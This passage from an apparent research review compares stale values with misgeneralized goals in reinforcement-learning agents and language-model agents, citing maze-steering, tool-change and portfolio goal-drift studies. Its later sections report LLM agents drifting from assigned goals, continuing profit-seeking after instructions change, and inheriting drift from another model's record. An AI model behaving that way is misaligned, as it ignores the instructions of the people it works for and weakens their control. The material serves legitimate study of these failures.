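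| | Confined near T1 | Coin moved | Frozen, then reward redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value once right for this state? | Yes | No | Yes, if training succeeded |
| Reward rule changed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrects after revisits with feedback? | Sarsa(λ) did, DreamerV2 with old data did not | Not without further training | No |
| Corrects after local news alone? | Only with suitable planning or replay | Not tested | No |
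| Best explanation | Stale value or stale model | Misgeneralized goal | Learning switched off |

Before the change, "reach T1" and "collect the most reward" coincided, so the agent near T1 could have learned either goal. For DreamerV2, there is good evidence that it had not learned "reach T1". Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only which old samples its replay buffer dropped, and the agent then switched to T2. If a fixed goal of reaching T1 had caused the failure, changing the buffer should not have fixed it.

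The agents in the CoinRun test were no longer training, so their repeated failure to get the coin is not evidence of how firmly they held their goal. The evidence for misgeneralization is that they ran past a visible coin on their first attempt, before any feedback could have mattered.

Suppose designers train a robot to bring red cups, freeze its network, and then decide that they want blue ones. The robot's values are now literally stale, because they fit the old reward and not the new one. But more experience can't update a frozen network, and the robot observes nothing different unless someone tells it about the new rule. It would be wrong to call this a misgeneralized goal, because the mismatch comes from a decision the designers made after training. They could check whether the robot learned the original goal by testing it under the old rule, with red cups in new places and other red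 objects nearby. If it still brings the cups, it learned what they originally asked for.

A network with a memory can adapt even when its weights are frozen, because it can respond to what happened earlier in an episode. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert. In the test, they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and collected more and more negative reward, although its observations included its past reward. It did far worse than a random policy. The agent had learned to follow its partner, and neither a stale value nor an unobservable change explains the failure, since the reward rule was unchanged and the agent could observe the negative reward.

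### Whether a model-free agent has a goal at all

Psychologists who study revaluation would object to saying that Sarsa(λ) has a goal. They would say it has only habits, because its choices don't depend on what an outcome is worth now, and that "its goal is T1" is just an observer's summary of its behavior.

Shah and colleagues accept the observer's summary as sufficient. Their definition requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as doing some task well, not that the system represents a goal or wants anything. The summary can also predict behaviour accurately. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores to three-quarters of the agent's choices, and correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training forced the agents to be so consistent, but a list of habits could also be consistent, so this doesn't show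 that the network contains a goal.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

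About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) tracked the position of the cheese. When researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 numbers to a high value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, with no retraining.

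This model-free network contained something that worked like a target, and editing it redirected the agent's existing skills. A table of action values has nothing similar to edit. But some places were hard to steer the agent to, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. The network also had at least two targets, and which one it followed depended on the maze. "It pursues the cheese when the cheese is close" therefore describes it better than any single goal does. In CoinRun, even the actor and the critic had different targets.

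The observer's summary of the agent's behavior is usually enough for diagnosis, because it lets us predict where the agent will go when features that used to occur together no longer do. Internal evidence matters more for repair, because a designer who can find the target inside the agent may be able to change it directly.

### Language-model agents after a silent change

Language model agents usually run with frozen weights, so they can adapt only through the text in their context. That text can include an outdated record of the model's past actions. An experimenter can check whether the record is causing a mistake by giving the same model the same task in a conversation with no history.

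In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three small services, including a calendar. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting. The service then changed one detail without announcing it. For example, it renamed the "attendees" field to "guests" and silently ignored the old name. In some tests, a number kept its range but changed its meaning, and the documentation didn't explain what it meant. In those tests, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63 per cent of the time, agents with experience of the old version succeeded 23 per cent of the time, and agents with experience of the current version always succeeded.

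In these tests, agents repeated an action that had been right before the service changed, which is the closest parallel to a stale value in a language model. The weights were the same in every group, so a goal learned in training can't explain the difference between groups. The change was hard to observe because the service accepted outdated requests as if they were correct. But even when the tool's definition listed the new field name, agents succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and at most 6 per cent of experienced agents looked anything up before acting. Checking the stored result afterwards helped, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

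*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents clearer feedback. Three groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the others returned failures. The working group changed without warning. The table gives the share of turns after the second scheduled change in which each model called no tool from the working group.

| Model | Group stayed the same | Earlier group worked again | Group that had never worked before |
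|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |

All four models had the most trouble with a group of tools that had never worked before, much as learners in earlier experiments were slow to notice when options they avoided had improved. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. With it, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek no longer missed that group, while the other two models still missed it about half the time. The two stronger models could evidently adapt but didn't by default.

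*AdaExploreBench* (2026) found that agents noticed more reliably when a different factor had become important than when a familiar factor's effect had reversed. They caught the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7 per cent of episodes, while the opposite happened in only 4.1 per cent.

Studies using a card-sorting test with hidden rule changes disagree about how well language models respond to feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that most models were more sensitive to feedback than people were. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models got no more accurate as they received more feedback on a rule.

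### Language-model agents whose objective changes

In those experiments the task stayed the same and the tools or rules changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, changed the objective itself. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with the overall goal of cutting carbon emissions. Their instructions were to maximise profit first, as a temporary step, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers were looking for early signs of intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means to its goal as a goal in itself.

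In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought anything that went against its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Across models, agents failed to sell polluting shares they already held more often than they bought new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single long message of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' replies in that phase with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, which is closer to a stale habit than to a new goal. However, most of the correlations behind the copying explanation weren't statistically significant.

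Training may still have played a part. In a separate test without a temporary goal, the researchers used news and emails to pressure agents to abandon their instructions. When the goal was plainly worded, agents told to maximise profit drifted more than agents told to cut emissions. That could reflect preferences from training or differences between the two sets of messages.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then let each model seek profit for 15 steps before rewriting its instructions with the goal of cutting emissions. They sent no message about the change, so the model saw the new instructions above a record of its own profit-seeking. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently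 kept seeking profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

The models that carried on as before had been given the new goal, so they could have noticed the change, although they may not have. A fixed preference for profit is unlikely to explain Claude's behaviour, because standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user in another test, where Menon and colleagues instructed models to maximise profit and then gave them a user's request to cut emissions.

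The best evidence that the record matters comes from runs in which the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several models that had resisted the same pressure on their own, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also drifted after taking over. They had done none of the earlier trading, and their weights had not changed. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered after a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order.
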